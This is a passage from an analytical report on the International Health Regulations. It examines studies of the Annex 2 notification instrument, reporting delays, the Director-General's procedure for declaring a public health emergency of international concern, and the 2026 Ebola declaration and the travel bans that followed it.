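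WHO learned of the cluster from public sources rather than through a notification. According to the chronology it later published, staff at its China office found the notice on the Wuhan commission's website. The same day, WHO's system for scanning open sources picked up a report about the cluster on ProMED, an online service that circulates outbreak news. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020, and its representative in China repeated the request the next day. Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, about two days after the first request, although Article 10 allows 24 hours. In its first public bulletin on the outbreak, on 5 January, WHO wrote only that its China office "was informed" of the cases, which many readers took to mean that the government had reported them.

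The new wording on respiratory clusters would have closely fitted the Wuhan patients. It would have removed any doubt about whether officials had to apply the four questions, but it would not have made information reach Beijing sooner. A Wuhan hospital alerted local disease control officials to the unusual pneumonia on 27 December. Three days later, doctors in the city were sharing a laboratory report that wrongly identified the SARS coronavirus. A single unverified result would not have met WHO's definition of a SARS case, but it gave officials reason to expect restrictions like those of 2003. The cause was also unknown, so they could have answered yes to two of the questions before the notice appeared. The Director-General declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020.

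## How well the four questions work in tests and in use

The Wuhan notice contained enough information to answer two of the four questions on the day it appeared, but most events are less clear. One case also cannot show whether officials in different countries would interpret the same facts the same way, or whether the events they flag are the ones that matter. The Regulations require WHO to study how Annex 2 works, and it commissioned two studies, carried out in 2009 and 2010. A separate group later applied the four questions to past outbreaks.

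### Ten invented events

One of the WHO studies measured reliability, meaning how consistently different people get the same result from the same test. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited the focal points of 193 countries to judge ten fictitious events from short descriptions, and 142 (74 percent) replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, respondents gave a personal opinion on whether it was notifiable, answered the four questions, and then decided whether their country should notify WHO under the IHR.

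The median agreement on that last decision was 78 percent. For six of the events, 76 to 91 percent of focal points chose to notify, but for the other four, the most common answer got only 54 to 60 percent.

Focal points agreed on cases that common sense could settle. Hardly anyone disputed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, or that accidental blast and burn injuries carried no risk of international spread. They split over a moderate rise in dengue cases, because Annex 2 gives no figure for how large a rise has to be. They also split over an infection with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, that was resistant to all antibiotics. Most thought it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was unusual. An official could argue that growing drug resistance is expected, although infections this resistant were rare at the time.

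The focal points disagreed most about the risk of international spread. Leaving out a polio case that needs no assessment, they answered four questions on each of nine events, making 36 judgements. On ten of these, fewer than 60 percent chose the most common answer, and five of the ten were about spread. One of the five concerned a pneumonia that had killed health workers and resembled SARS. Such a disease could clearly spread worldwide, but Annex 2's examples deal more with the circumstances of an event than the nature of the disease, so an official could conclude that spread was not imminent.

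To check whether the answers were correct as well as consistent, the researchers gave the same survey to seven public health experts and counted an answer as correct if at least five of them chose it. The experts judged five events notifiable and four not. They could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. Yet 78 percent of focal points would have notified it. By the experts' standard, the typical focal point correctly classified four of the five notifiable events (a sensitivity of 80 percent) but only two of the four others (a specificity of 50 percent). These percentages are based on only nine events.

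The experts were also using Annex 2, so their answers show how experienced readers apply the questions, not whether the events would have turned out to matter. Six of the seven had attended a WHO consultation on the annex in 2008, but the group still failed to reach five matching votes on nine of the 36 judgements.

Many focal points also ignored the rule that two yes answers require notification. About 64 percent did so at least once, and the rule was ignored in 15 percent of all assessments. This did little harm on the invented events. If everyone had followed the rule, the typical focal point would have correctly dismissed one of the four non-notifiable events instead of two, and would not have identified a significantly larger share of the notifiable ones. The experts followed the rule every time and still dismissed all four, because they answered yes less readily.

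Some error remains even when no judgement is needed, as with polio. No more than 91 percent of focal points chose notification for any event in the survey, including polio, so at least 9 percent either gave the wrong answer on polio or did not know. Lack of practice may be part of the reason, since 18 percent had not used Annex 2 in the previous year and another 51 percent had used it less than once a month.

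### Real outbreaks, judged in hindsight

Ten events are too few to measure sensitivity and specificity with any precision. Michael Edelstein and three colleagues used 175 real events in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012). They took these from a published list of emerging infections between 1940 and 2004, starting with the most recent. The list included new diseases, known diseases on the rise and drug-resistant strains. One investigator applied the four questions to each event, using only what people knew at the time, and flagged 124.

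Three experts then judged the events in hindsight, without knowing which ones the investigator had flagged. They scored four statements that restated the questions in the past tense: the event had a serious effect, it was unusual or unexpected, it spread internationally, and it led to travel or trade restrictions. An event counted as a real international concern if the combined scores supported at least two of the four statements.

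| | Real concern | Not a real concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the four questions | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The questions flagged 44 of the 46 real concerns, a sensitivity of 95.6 percent. They correctly left 49 of the other 129 events unflagged, a specificity of 38 percent. The paper gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that were real concerns, as 35.8 percent, although 44 out of 124 is 35.5 percent. An earlier WHO workshop tried the instrument on ten events in 2006 and found a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 55 percent, but WHO never published the details.

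Most of the false alarms seem to come from the first two questions. The investigator's answer on seriousness matched the experts' later verdict for 49.7 percent of events, about the rate expected from random guessing, and the answer on unusualness matched for 58.3 percent. Agreement was 81.1 percent on spread and 96 percent on restrictions. The last figure probably overstates how well the question works, since few outbreaks lead to trade or travel restrictions and a "no" will usually be right.

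The experts' judgments are a better standard of truth than the one in the reliability study, because the experts knew how each event had ended. But they used the same four criteria as the test, so if those criteria were wrong, the comparison would not reveal it. Their threshold was also far below that of a PHEIC, since they found 46 real concerns in a sample of 175. The 95.6 percent therefore measures how well the questions identify events that WHO should hear about, most of which would never become emergencies.

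The sample also limits the result. All 175 events had been reported in the scientific literature, so the result does not apply to outbreaks that nobody recorded. Of these events, 126 were from WHO's regions for the Americas and Europe, and none were chemical or radiological accidents. Unlike national officials, the investigator did not have to consult a minister or protect a country's exports.

### How many alarms are real

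The positive predictive value depends on how common real concerns are among the events that officials assess, which statisticians call the base rate. The formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In the study, 46 of the 175 events were real, or about a quarter. If one event in twenty were real, 50 of every 1,000 would be, and the questions would flag 48 of them. They would also flag 62 percent of the 950 harmless events, or 589. Only 48 of the 637 alarms, about one in thirteen, would then be real.

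| Real events per 1,000 | Real events flagged | Harmless events flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 (as in the study) | 251 | 457 | About 1 in 3 |
| 50 | 48 | 589 | About 1 in 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 614 | Fewer than 1 in 60 |

The total number of alarms falls only from 708 to 637 to 624 across the rows, even though real events become 26 times rarer. With specificity this low, the number of flagged events is a poor guide to how dangerous a year has been.

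Nobody knows the base rate that focal points face. Edelstein's team thought it might be higher than in their sample, because officials discard obviously trivial events before applying Annex 2. It could also be lower, because every event in the sample was notable enough to be published.

Both groups of researchers accepted the false alarms because missing a dangerous outbreak could do great harm and states sent few notifications in those years. In 2009 WHO found little evidence that states used Annex 2 often or routinely. If notifications increased, Edelstein's team would define "serious" and "unusual" more tightly and train focal points better, but would still put sensitivity first. The argument for accepting false alarms is weaker for a government that expects its report to lead to travel bans, because the bans would hurt that country while others benefited from the report.

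### Broad wording and reluctant officials

The other WHO study asked focal points about their own practice, so it had no set of correct answers to compare their replies with. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, interviewed 29 focal points by telephone and then surveyed 133 online. About 77 percent said they always or usually used Annex 2 to assess potential emergencies, and 95 percent said it was always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify. The researchers warned that respondents may have wanted to please WHO.

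These answers did not fit with a study of WHO's own databases, which found that focal points still notified few events. Anema and colleagues suggested that broad criteria may lead to too few reports, not too many, as many people had assumed, because they give officials more room to decide that an event does not qualify. In the tests, where reporting had no consequences, people who were unsure tended to flag the event, but a ministry under pressure may choose not to. The researchers had no direct evidence for this, but it would explain how an instrument with a sensitivity above 90 percent could produce so few notifications.

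They proposed that WHO publish more worked examples, so that a focal point arguing with its own government could point to a similar case that required notification. Two-thirds of the focal points wanted more examples, and half wanted case thresholds for particular diseases. Thresholds would leave less to argue about, but nobody can set one for a disease that has not yet appeared.

Annex 2 is supposed to cover every kind of hazard, but focal points were much better equipped to use it for infections. About 95 percent had access to data on new influenza subtypes, 39 percent to data on chemical contamination and 29 percent to data on radionuclear spills. States do sometimes report hazards other than infections. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, WHO's secure website for focal points carried 24 events that the United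 States had reported by December 2011, including an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood-thinning drug. Twelve involved influenza.

At the state level in the US, the short list of always-notifiable diseases was more widely used than the four questions. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* reports a 2009 survey of state epidemiologists. More than 90 percent of the 47 jurisdictions that replied required suspected cases of the four listed diseases to be reported within 24 hours of diagnosis, but only a quarter reported using WHO's algorithm to assess risk.

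### How events reach WHO

WHO now finds many events itself. In 2024 it assessed more than 1.2 million raw signals, such as news reports, and identified and verified 429 events with actual or potential international implications (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly Daily update*, 2025). That is about 36 a month, close to the average of 35 new events a month in a set of WHO slides from 2023.

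In 2022, focal points or other official national channels were the first to report 55 percent of events to WHO, a larger share than in the previous five years, according to an account of a WHO report in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay.

PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024) gives more detailed figures for the Americas, covering 118 events between July 2023 and March 2024. Focal points were the first source for 75 of them (64 percent), and other national authorities for another 19. Over the same period, PAHO's staff screened about 1.64 million articles, picked out 1,590 possible signals and asked governments to verify 22. Governments answered 19 of these requests, and the three unanswered ones had all gone to Venezuela. For 2025, PAHO counted 157 events, and focal points had officially reported 78 of them, or about half.

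After assessment, PAHO considered 59 of the 118 events to be of substantiated international concern. This success rate of one in two is better than the validity study's one in three, but the comparison is loose because the 118 include events that nobody notified under Annex 2. Subtracting the Americas from PAHO's global totals leaves 264 events, of which 250 (95 percent) were of substantiated concern. The other regions are unlikely to judge events so much better. PAHO points out that regions follow different protocols for recording events, and some probably leave doubtful ones out of the database.

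The number of events per country is also hard to interpret. Mexico had 19 in those eight and a half months, while ten of the 35 countries in the region, most of them small, had none. A zero may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed an event, or that the government knew of one and did not report it.

Many of the event updates WHO posts on its secure website do not depend on the four questions. WHO reported to the Assembly in 2024 that it had posted 87 updates in 2023. Of these, 29 concerned human infections with avian or other animal influenza viruses, and measles came next with seven. The largest group therefore comes mainly from the single-case rule.

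### How long reporting takes

Focal points report that they often miss the 24-hour deadline. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) received replies from 121 of 196 focal points in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19. About 69 percent said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28 percent said they took 48 to 72 hours. The second group missed the deadline, and much of the first may have too.

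Approval by superiors takes up part of that time. In the 2009–2010 survey, 89 percent of focal points called the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40 percent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. In 2019, more than 35 percent needed clearance from officials in other ministries or agencies.

WHO told the Assembly in 2024 that delays in notifying events and in answering its verification requests had continued in 2023, but it gave no figures. Two years later, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, was still asking WHO to report how many verification requests went unanswered within 24 hours, and why. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether governments are getting faster.

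The deadline covers only the last part of the delay. PAHO tracks the median time from the onset of an event to the day PAHO first receives information about it, and lists values of 15 and 12 days. A country that met every deadline after detection would take at most three days, 48 hours to assess the event and 24 to notify it. Most of the delay must therefore come from noticing the outbreak and getting word of it to the capital.

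### Why governments hold back

Only 5 percent of the focal points in the 2019 survey said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. Some of their reasons were ordinary, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spread or patients who had already gone home to another country. One respondent wrote "maybe fear of its impact".

Far more admitted to pressures that affect how quickly they report. About 53 percent cited concern about what WHO would do with the information, such as passing it to other countries, and the same share cited uncertainty about how to report. Confidentiality worried 45 percent, while 41 percent cited their lack of authority to notify and 41 percent cited political difficulties. More cited damage to the country's image (40 percent) than damage to tourism or trade (33 percent).

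The earlier survey asked what worried focal points about contacting WHO early. Unnecessary media attention worried 28 percent, alarm within their own government 25 percent, and travel or trade restrictions 18 percent, while 42 percent had none of the listed concerns. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the higher figures in 2019 do not prove that fear had grown.

Better wording in Annex 2 would neither give focal points the authority to send a notification nor reassure governments about who will read it. Both surveys went to focal points, but senior officials above them often make the decision, so fear of lost trade may influence it more than the answers suggest.

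## How the Director-General declares an international emergency

Three articles of the IHR govern the Director-General's decision to declare a PHEIC. Article 12 sets out the steps and the factors the Director-General must consider, Article 48 creates the Emergency Committee, and Article 49 covers the committee's meetings and the final decision.

### Consulting the affected state

WHO staff first assess the event, and the Director-General forms a view that a PHEIC is occurring. Under Article 12(2), this view is only a "preliminary determination", which the Director-General must discuss with the government of the affected country, or with both governments if the outbreak is in two countries.

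The Director-General and the government of the country where the event is occurring have 48 hours to reach a consensus on whether it is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). If they agree that it is, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee for its views on temporary recommendations, the non-binding advice to countries that accompanies a PHEIC. If they do not reach a consensus, Article 12(3) requires the Director-General to decide under the procedure in Article 49, after the committee has met and the government has presented its case.

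*A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), Reza Khabook's post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that the Director-General's duty to consult means a declaration is "not a unilateral act". That is right about the procedure, but if a government refuses to agree, the only effect is that a committee considers whether there is an emergency.

The 48-hour period is the only deadline in the procedure. The IHR do not limit how long the Director-General may take to form a preliminary view, convene the committee or decide after it has met, so a Director-General who is in doubt can wait for weeks without breaking the rules.

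### Five matters to weigh and no score

Under Article 12(4), the Director-General must consider five matters when deciding whether an event is a PHEIC:

- information from the affected state or states
- the decision instrument in Annex 2
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
- scientific principles, the available scientific evidence and other relevant information
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

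The Annex 2 algorithm is only one of five factors the Director-General must consider, and the Director-General doesn't have to declare an emergency however many of its four questions are answered yes. Requiring a declaration after two yes answers would produce far too many declarations, since the questions flagged most of the past outbreaks that Edelstein's team tested. The Director-General declared only one international emergency in 2024, over mpox.

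Article 12(4) gives no weights to the five matters, and it is not always clear whether one of them favours a declaration. If other countries seem likely to close their borders to the affected state, the Director-General might see this as a reason to declare an emergency, because WHO could then issue formal advice against closures. But a declaration might also frighten more governments into closing their borders, which would be a reason not to declare one. Two Directors-General could therefore disagree about whether the same risk favours a declaration, and both would have considered it as Article 12 requires.

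### Whether the committee must advise first

The text is ambiguous about whether the Director-General must hear from the committee before declaring an emergency.

On one reading, if the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare one without asking the Emergency Committee whether it exists. Article 12(2) then requires the committee's views only on temporary recommendations, and the committee is asked about the emergency itself only if the state disagrees. The drafters would have had little reason to write two routes if the committee had to advise on the emergency in both. Under Article 48, the committee also gives its views "at the request of the Director-General", so it cannot insist on being asked. Khabook's account on Völkerrechtsblog follows this reading.

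On the other reading, the Director-General must always consult the committee before deciding. Under Article 12(4), the Director-General "shall consider" the committee's advice, with no exception for cases where the affected state agrees. The word "preliminary" in Article 12(2) suggests that the real decision comes later, and Article 49 uses "final determination" only for the step after the committee has given its views. Article 48 also lists whether an event is a PHEIC first among the subjects on which the committee advises.

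Until May 2026, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring an emergency. That month, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an Ebola emergency two days before it met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement announcing the declaration, cites Article 12(2) as its basis. It lists three of the five matters as ones Tedros had considered, omitting Annex 2 and the committee's advice. The list is not meant to be complete, so he may also have used Annex 2, but he could not have considered the committee's advice because it had not yet met. Three days later, he told reporters that he had acted under Article 12 "in view of the need for urgent action" (WHO, 2026).

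The committee still advised on the emergency and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), so the question of what would happen if it disagreed after a declaration did not arise. In that case, the Director-General could keep the declaration in place, because the committee's advice is not binding. If the committee persuaded the Director-General that the event had never met the definition of an emergency, withdrawing the declaration would be harder, because Article 12(5) provides for ending an emergency when the event "no longer meets" that definition.

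The first reading better explains why Article 12 has two routes, but it makes "shall consider" almost meaningless whenever the affected state agrees. Declaring before the committee meets may also save little time, since the committee can meet by video or exchange electronic messages. An early declaration does not bring temporary recommendations any sooner, because the Director-General needs the committee's views before issuing them. Between 17 and 22 May 2026, countries had no temporary recommendations, only a list headed "WHO advice".

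### The Emergency Committee at work

The Director-General appoints the roster from which most committee members come, and each State Party can have one expert of its choice added to the roster. For each event, the Director-General chooses members with relevant expertise, with regard to geographical balance, and can appoint technical advisers to help them. The IHR do not set the committee's size. According to WHO, sixteen members and two advisers took part in the mpox meeting of 25 February 2025, which lasted five hours.

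The affected government can make its case to the Director-General during the 48-hour consultation and to the committee. It can also nominate an expert for the committee, but the word "should" in Article 48 means that including one is not strictly required. The government may not ask to postpone the committee's meeting to prepare its presentation.

The committee elects its own chair, currently Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria for the 2026 Ebola epidemic. The Director-General sets the agenda and gives the members information on the event, including what the governments concerned have sent, and any temporary recommendations he proposes. The members may know the disease well, but they depend largely on WHO for the facts of the outbreak.

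After each meeting, the Emergency Committee writes a brief summary report. Articles 48 and 49 do not specify how it should reach a view when members disagree, or whether a member can record a dissent. The rules for the Review Committee, which advises on how the IHR work, are much more detailed. It decides by majority vote, any member can add a dissenting report, and nobody may change its report without its consent. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO's general regulations for expert committees also apply to the Emergency Committee and may fill some of these gaps.

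Outsiders may learn little about how divided a committee was. WHO described the mpox committee's February 2025 advice as unanimous, but in May 2026 it wrote that the Ebola committee's advice "aligned with" the Director-General's determination, which leaves open whether any member disagreed.

The committee meets in private, but Article 49 requires the Director-General to send all States Parties the committee's views and the names of its members, along with the decision and any temporary recommendations. The Director-General must then make this information public. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the Ebola committee met on 18 August 2026, the Director-General issued new recommendations on 24 August, and the meeting report followed on 28 August, ten days after the meeting.

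No rule fixes how often the committee meets. In practice, its meetings follow the schedule of the temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The Director-General must seek the committee's views before doing so. The first Ebola recommendations dated from 22 May, so they reached their three-month limit four days after the August meeting. The committee met for a third time on 17 November, and the next day the Director-General determined that the emergency was continuing, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

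### How an emergency ends

A PHEIC lasts until the Director-General ends it, although its temporary recommendations have an expiry date. To end one, the Director-General follows steps similar to those for declaring it, consulting the affected states and seeking the committee's views before making the final decision.

The 2024 amendments made the test for ending an emergency more explicit. The Director-General must find that the event no longer meets the definition of a PHEIC, after considering the same matters as for a declaration, except Annex 2. Leaving out Annex 2 makes sense because its four questions are meant for deciding whether to report a new event. Whether an outbreak was unexpected when it began, for example, has little bearing on whether it is still an emergency a year later.

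An event must meet every part of the definition to be a PHEIC, so it stops being one when any part no longer holds, even if people are still falling ill. For example, an epidemic might continue in one country but no longer pose a risk to others, or it might have become too familiar to count as extraordinary. After the emergency ends, the Director-General can still issue temporary recommendations to prevent the disease from returning or to detect it quickly if it does.

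An affected government can propose that the Director-General end an emergency and can argue for this before the committee. It has good reason to do so if other countries are still restricting its trade or travellers. But, as with a declaration, it has no vote.

An emergency can also end for one country while it continues in another. The declaration of May 2026 covered the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By the August meeting, Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, and WHO reported that the committee praised its government for controlling the disease so quickly. The Director-General's renewed determination that month referred only to the epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

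### The case for a single decider

The main alternative to a decision by the Director-General would be a vote by governments, but the World Health Assembly ordinarily meets only once a year. A smaller body of states could meet more often, but its members would include countries that expected to lose trade or to pay for the response. Under the IHR, these governments can lobby the Director-General, but none can block a declaration.

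One official can also act faster than a group. Tedros did not have to wait for a quorum in May 2026, and Khabook praises the speed of the declaration while criticizing how governments responded. The IHR allow the Director-General to act quickly but do not require it. A hesitant Director-General can delay a declaration for as long as a divided council could, and no other WHO official can declare a PHEIC.

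During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, several governments proposed allowing the Director-General or WHO's regional directors to declare regional emergencies. The Review Committee warned that this could duplicate or fragment alert systems already under strain, and noted that Directors-General had used PHEICs for outbreaks confined largely to one region. The final amendments did not include the proposals.

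The negotiators left unchanged the rule that the Director-General makes the final determination. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, count more than 300 proposed amendments, of which governments adopted a small fraction. They see this result as an implicit endorsement of the IHR's structure. But it is weak evidence that governments support a single decider, because the negotiators had limited time and adopted only what they could all accept.

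The third argument is that it is clear who is responsible for the decision. Because the Director-General must publish the committee's views, outsiders can compare the advice with the decision. This helps, but the Director-General has no explicit duty to explain a departure from the advice, and no court or panel can overturn a declaration. If a state believes that WHO has misapplied the IHR, the dispute goes to the Assembly under Article 56, which does not suspend the declaration in the meantime.

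The committee has more influence than its advisory role suggests, because Directors-General have almost always followed its advice. The one clear exception was the mpox declaration of 2022. The Director-General's power to decide when to convene the committee may therefore matter more than the power to overrule it, since the committee cannot advise on an outbreak until it is convened.

### The case against

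Governments appoint the Director-General through the Assembly, and WHO depends on their money. The United States was WHO's largest single contributor, and the loss of its funding has forced WHO to cut programmes, including some in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Khabook does not claim that money influenced any declaration, but the cuts show how much WHO can lose when a large donor leaves.

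Governments also have strong reasons to care whether an emergency is declared. In *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), Mark Eccleston-Turner, a specialist in global health law, describes a declaration as a "clarion call" for political, financial and technical support. An affected government may want that support but fear that a declaration could lead to travel bans, and richer governments may not want to pay.

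Eccleston-Turner and Wenham (2021), in *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, argue that the process has become increasingly politicised, and that the legal criteria now appear to matter less than the political motive for a declaration or its intended result. A Director-General might, for instance, delay a declaration to keep a government cooperating, or bring one forward to raise money. Either choice could help control an outbreak, but neither aim is among the five matters in Article 12(4), unless "other relevant information" covers it. Such choices would also make it harder for other governments to predict when WHO will declare an emergency.

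This criticism concerns how the Director-General uses the power, and a different decision-maker would not necessarily do better. A council would let governments with the same interests vote on the decision. The experts on the Emergency Committee would be less exposed to pressure over budgets and reappointment, but the Director-General chooses them, and they meet for a few hours every few months. Requiring the Director-General to publish reasons under each of the five headings would address the criticism more directly, because it would make a political motive harder to hide.

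Habibi and colleagues warn that the 2024 amendments could politicise the IHR further, because they give WHO new duties to help countries obtain medicines and vaccines during an emergency, and countries may expect more in return for their cooperation. As more comes to depend on a declaration, governments will have more reason to lobby for or against one.

A second weakness is that the Director-General relies heavily on information from the government of the country with the outbreak. Unofficial sources only partly make up for this, because WHO cannot send experts into a country that refuses them. In the May 2026 statement, Tedros thanked the leaders of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" about the risk to other countries. A less frank government could have left him with much less information. Replacing the Director-General with a committee or council would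 not solve this, because either would depend on the same reports.

The criteria are also vague. The IHR do not define "extraordinary", and almost any serious outbreak near a border could "potentially" require a coordinated response, so the definition excludes few of the events the Director-General is likely to consider. Khabook argues that the threshold is deliberately broad, to encourage states to report early and to give WHO a full picture of emerging threats. But the duty to notify already serves both purposes, so they are weak reasons to make the test for declarations broad too.

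The 2024 amendments kept the definition of a PHEIC and added one for a higher level, the pandemic emergency. Whenever there is a PHEIC, Article 12 now requires the Director-General to decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Wenham, Eccleston-Turner and Upton (2024), in *What the new "pandemic emergency" concept could mean for global health security*, called for more clarity about what the new concept will mean.

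## What a declaration sets in motion, and the pandemic emergency level added in 2024

When the Director-General declares a PHEIC, most of the resulting legal duties fall on WHO. It must issue recommendations, which governments are free to ignore, and help countries obtain medical supplies. The largest effects come from voluntary decisions by donors, who may send money, and governments, which may bar travellers from the country that reported the outbreak.

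### Recommendations, money and supplies

Under Article 15, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations once there is a PHEIC. Article 18 lists what they may contain, from no special measures to compulsory vaccination, quarantine or refusing entry to people who may be infected. Before recommending anything strict, the Director-General must consider whether a milder measure would protect health equally well. Temporary recommendations cannot continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, so they last at most about two years. For longer-lasting risks, WHO can issue standing recommendations on the advice of the Review Committee.

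WHO's Ebola recommendations of 22 May 2026 varied with each country's risk, which it rated as very high for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high for Uganda and for countries that share a land border with either, and low for all others. It advised the two affected governments to follow each patient's contacts for 21 days and to screen travellers leaving the country. It asked neighbouring countries to investigate any cluster of unexplained deaths within 24 hours. It asked little of other countries beyond informing travellers and preparing to recognise a case. Every country was also asked to report each quarter on how it was carrying out the advice.

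A declaration can also allow WHO to share information that a state gave it in confidence. Under Article 11, WHO generally may not pass on what a state has told it in a notification to other governments until one of several conditions is met, and one of these is that the Director-General has declared a PHEIC.

The IHR provide no money when an emergency is declared. By 20 May 2026 Tedros had approved $3.9 million for the Ebola response from WHO's own contingency fund, a small sum for an epidemic in a war zone. The 2024 amendments created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to identify sources of funding and attract voluntary contributions. Habibi and colleagues point out that this is less than the new fund developing countries had asked for.

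The effect of a declaration depends on donors, whose record is mixed. The European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian aid for the 2026 epidemic and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, but Khabook's post on Völkerrechtsblog describes persistent shortfalls in the field. Experts said WHO's 2024 declaration of an mpox emergency had done little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly, according to PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*. It was the second mpox emergency within two years, Cullinan (2026) notes in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*.

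WHO can send staff without a declaration because Article 13 lets it help any state that asks, but a declaration makes it easier to justify moving people quickly. Anderson (2026) reports in *WHO*, an article for the news site Health Policy Watch, that 35 experts from WHO and the Congolese health ministry reached Bunia, a city in the epidemic area, on 20 May 2026 with nearly seven tonnes of supplies.

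A PHEIC is also the usual occasion for WHO to use its Emergency Use Listing procedure, a quick review of vaccines, tests and treatments that do not yet have full approval. United Nations agencies can then buy the listed products, and national regulators with few staff can rely on WHO's review. A PHEIC is not strictly required. In August 2024 Tedros opened the procedure for two mpox vaccines several days before he declared the emergency.

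In May 2026 there was no vaccine to list. The Ebola epidemic was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's research lead told reporters that doses of the most promising candidate were six to nine months away, Anderson reported. The declaration also started a 100-day count outside WHO. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which promotes the goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, counted 17 May as the first day in *Day Zero* (2026). That period ended in late August. At the end of November WHO was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

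### What governments and courts make of it

A PHEIC can affect people through national law. Khabook cites research on COVID-19 finding that governments routinely invoked the PHEIC in their decrees and used it to justify restrictions. National courts also considered it when judging whether the restrictions were lawful and proportionate. A declaration is good evidence that a danger is serious, but it does not show that a particular lockdown is the right response. WHO's recommendations bear more directly on that question, and a court could count them against a measure that goes much further than they do.

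WHO cannot order a lockdown or close a border. When the US government rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, it argued that they would let WHO order global lockdowns. But the amended text still defines temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice", and Article 3 still affirms states' sovereign right to make their own health laws. No article lets WHO punish a government for ignoring its advice.

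For the same reason, WHO cannot make a government keep its borders open. In 2026 this limit mattered far more.

### Article 43 and the entry bans of 2026

Article 43 allows a state to go further than WHO recommends if its measure protects health at least as well as WHO's advice would. The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative would. The state must base it on scientific principles and the available evidence, including any WHO guidance.

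Further duties apply if a measure significantly interferes with international traffic, which generally means refusing entry or departure, or delaying people or goods for more than 24 hours. The state must tell WHO within 48 hours of introducing such a measure and give its reasons, unless WHO recommended the measure. It must also review any additional measure within three months. WHO may ask the state to reconsider. Khabook writes that states must revise or remove measures that WHO finds unjustified, but WHO's certified copy only allows WHO to request this.

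A country affected by another's restrictions could already ask for consultations. The 2024 amendments let it do so through the Director-General, who may help the two governments reach a solution. What the governments tell each other stays confidential unless they agree otherwise. If talks fail, the country can use the IHR's general dispute procedure, which does not suspend the restriction.

When he declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May, Tedros advised that "No country should close its borders" or restrict travel and trade. WHO said closures push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks them, harm local economies, and make it harder to get staff and supplies to the outbreak. In the formal recommendations five days later, WHO used softer language, stating that flight suspensions and entry bans "are not recommended" at that time.

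Several governments had already tightened travel rules by then. *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (Reuters, 2026) lists measures up to mid-July. *Ebola virus* (The National, 2026) reports the United Arab Emirates' ban, and *Kuwait bans travellers from three Ebola-affected countries* (Al Amir, 2026) reports the latest one.

| Government | Announced or in effect | Measure |
|---|---|---|
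| United States | 18 May | Bars certain non-citizens who were in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the past 21 days |
| Jordan | 19 May | Suspends entry for travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda |
| Bahrain | 19 May | Suspends entry for foreign travellers from the same three countries as the US order, for 30 days |
| Canada | 27 May | Bars residents of the three countries for 90 days |
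| United Arab Emirates | 5 June | Bars passengers arriving from the three countries |
| Kuwait | 2 December | Bars foreigners who visited the three countries in the past 21 days |

According to CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas* (2026), the American ban depends on where a person has been in the past 21 days, the period for which WHO advises monitoring people exposed to the virus. Khabook describes the ban as based on nationality, and it first applied only to non-citizens, so two passengers on the same flight could be treated differently because of their passports. On 22 May the US government gave itself the power to apply the ban to permanent residents as well. From 13 July it also stopped US citizens in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from flying home commercially until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country.

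Other governments kept their borders open. The EU's Health Security Committee decided on 22 May that it did not need to screen passengers arriving from the affected countries. In June the United States urged European governments to impose restrictions of their own, hoping to keep the virus away from the football World Cup. The European Commission replied that there was no evidence that additional border measures were needed.

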